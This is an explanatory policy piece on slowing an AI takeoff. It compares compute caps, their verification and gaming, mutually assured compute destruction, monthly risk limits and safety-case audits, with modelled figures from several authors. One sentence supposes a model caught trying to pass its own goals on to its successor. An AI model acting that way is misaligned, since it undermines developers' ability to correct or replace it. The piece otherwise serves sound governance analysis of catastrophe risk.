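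The danger is greater with an international agreement, which might last much longer. Chips that nobody may use for AI research would accumulate for years, and a very fast takeoff could follow if the agreement collapsed. AI Futures Project calls this stockpile "dry tinder". In *AI 2040*, the group proposes mutually assured compute destruction, under which a country that breaks the agreement can expect to lose its data centres.

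Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that this would work. Other countries would have to detect a violation and destroy the chips very quickly, because an intelligence explosion with that many chips might be over within days. Even if they destroyed the chips later, the cheater could keep discoveries that gave it a decisive advantage in rebuilding. A simpler precaution would be to limit how many chips the countries build, though this would reduce the economic benefits that make such an agreement attractive.

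### How well auditors could check

All the estimates so far assume that companies obey the cap. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic system could verify a slowdown if companies were under strong pressure to cheat, but they believe additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% for AI research might really be using 21%. The longest possible delay would then drop from about 13 months to 10, so an error of this size would weaken the cap but not make it useless.

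Dean and Larsen would also like false reports to have legal consequences. At first, companies would publish their figures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. Later, companies would report the figures in financial disclosures or under a dedicated law, with penalties serious enough to deter cheating. Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully themselves to avoid signing something false.

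The policy writer Anton Leicht is more sceptical. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he writes that limits on computing power and other inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they are also "fairly easy to game". A company that expects to lose a research race gives up little by agreeing to a cap. Leicht mentions Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that Meta might move computing power from research to customers, and adds that cynics might point to Meta's poor record on breakthroughs.

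Leicht also doubts that regular reports are enough, and asks what could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. Dean and Larsen's two-week reports would reduce this problem. A company that broke its cap right after one report might be caught after two weeks instead of three months, although auditors would still need time to investigate.

He expects politicians to slow AI down before long, and fears that without a good method they will use a crude one, such as closing a laboratory or banning new models. He thinks lasting restraint would need limits on inputs, safety standards that companies must meet before they continue, and limits on the speed of progress itself, used in sequence. A cap that is easy to game might then be a reasonable first step, as long as nobody treats it as the whole plan.

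### Limiting risk instead of chips

A government could also limit danger directly and let companies go as fast as they safely can. In August AI Futures Project thought this would be the best system if governments could run it well. Several independent groups would inspect each company and estimate its risk for the coming period, which would have to stay below a limit such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. AI Futures Project points out that a 1% monthly risk is enormous by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

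A risk limit would slow companies down most when their AI was most dangerous, unlike a cap set at a constant percentage. It would also reward precautions that a cap doesn't. For instance, if staff caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the company could lower its risk by withdrawing that model. Under a cap, the company would only have to continue more slowly.

Slowing an AI takeoff does not always make it safer. Gan separates the danger of keeping a powerful model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of building a stronger one, which depends on how far AI advances. A slower takeoff adds months of use without changing the danger of building stronger models. It reduces the total danger only if people use the time to learn how to make AI safer, so it matters whether the chips freed by the cap go to safety research or to customers.

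Gan's model combines a monthly limit on risk with a maximum delay of 12 months, which is meant to keep a rival from overtaking. It assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from AI Futures Project's example. By the end, safety research would have to make AI about 57 times less dangerous than it would otherwise be, which means halving the danger almost six times. With every chip working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The takeoff can last at most 30 months, so the two limits cannot both be met if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

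If safety research is productive enough, a company can do very well by working only on safety at first and then repeating the full-speed schedule with a small share of the much larger stock of chips it has by then. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, and the 8% depends entirely on that number. By contrast, a cap on compute produces a fairly predictable delay, but nobody can say how much risk remains at the end.

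In the companion paper on dividing compute, Gan finds that taking chips from customers for extra safety research can reduce risk considerably without slowing capabilities. Doing this early in the takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lose about two months' worth of service. Whether to take the chips from customers or from research depends partly on the share of its computing power a company already uses for research. Above about 64%, taking them from research sacrifices less for the same gain in safety. Dean and Larsen's invented company uses 66%, just above that threshold.

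By the end of November, AI Futures Project was publishing arguments against relying on risk limits for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises a popular version of these limits, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected. Blocking a deployment also does nothing about research methods that somebody has already stolen.

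Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their judgement, under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might carry on much as before but with official approval. This seems a serious problem for any limit on risk, including the 1% limit, because an auditor who can't tell whether a model is safe can't reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk.

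Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland has more hope for caps on research compute. Amodei's approach would delay careful companies less, while a cap would hold back every company equally and give a hostile government less chance to single one out.

Plans that rely on safety audits instead of a cap would still need much of the same verification. If auditors rejected a company's safeguards, the company would have to stop some of its training until it fixed them, and someone would have to check that it had stopped. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI down, with or without a cap, therefore depends on verified figures for how companies use their chips.
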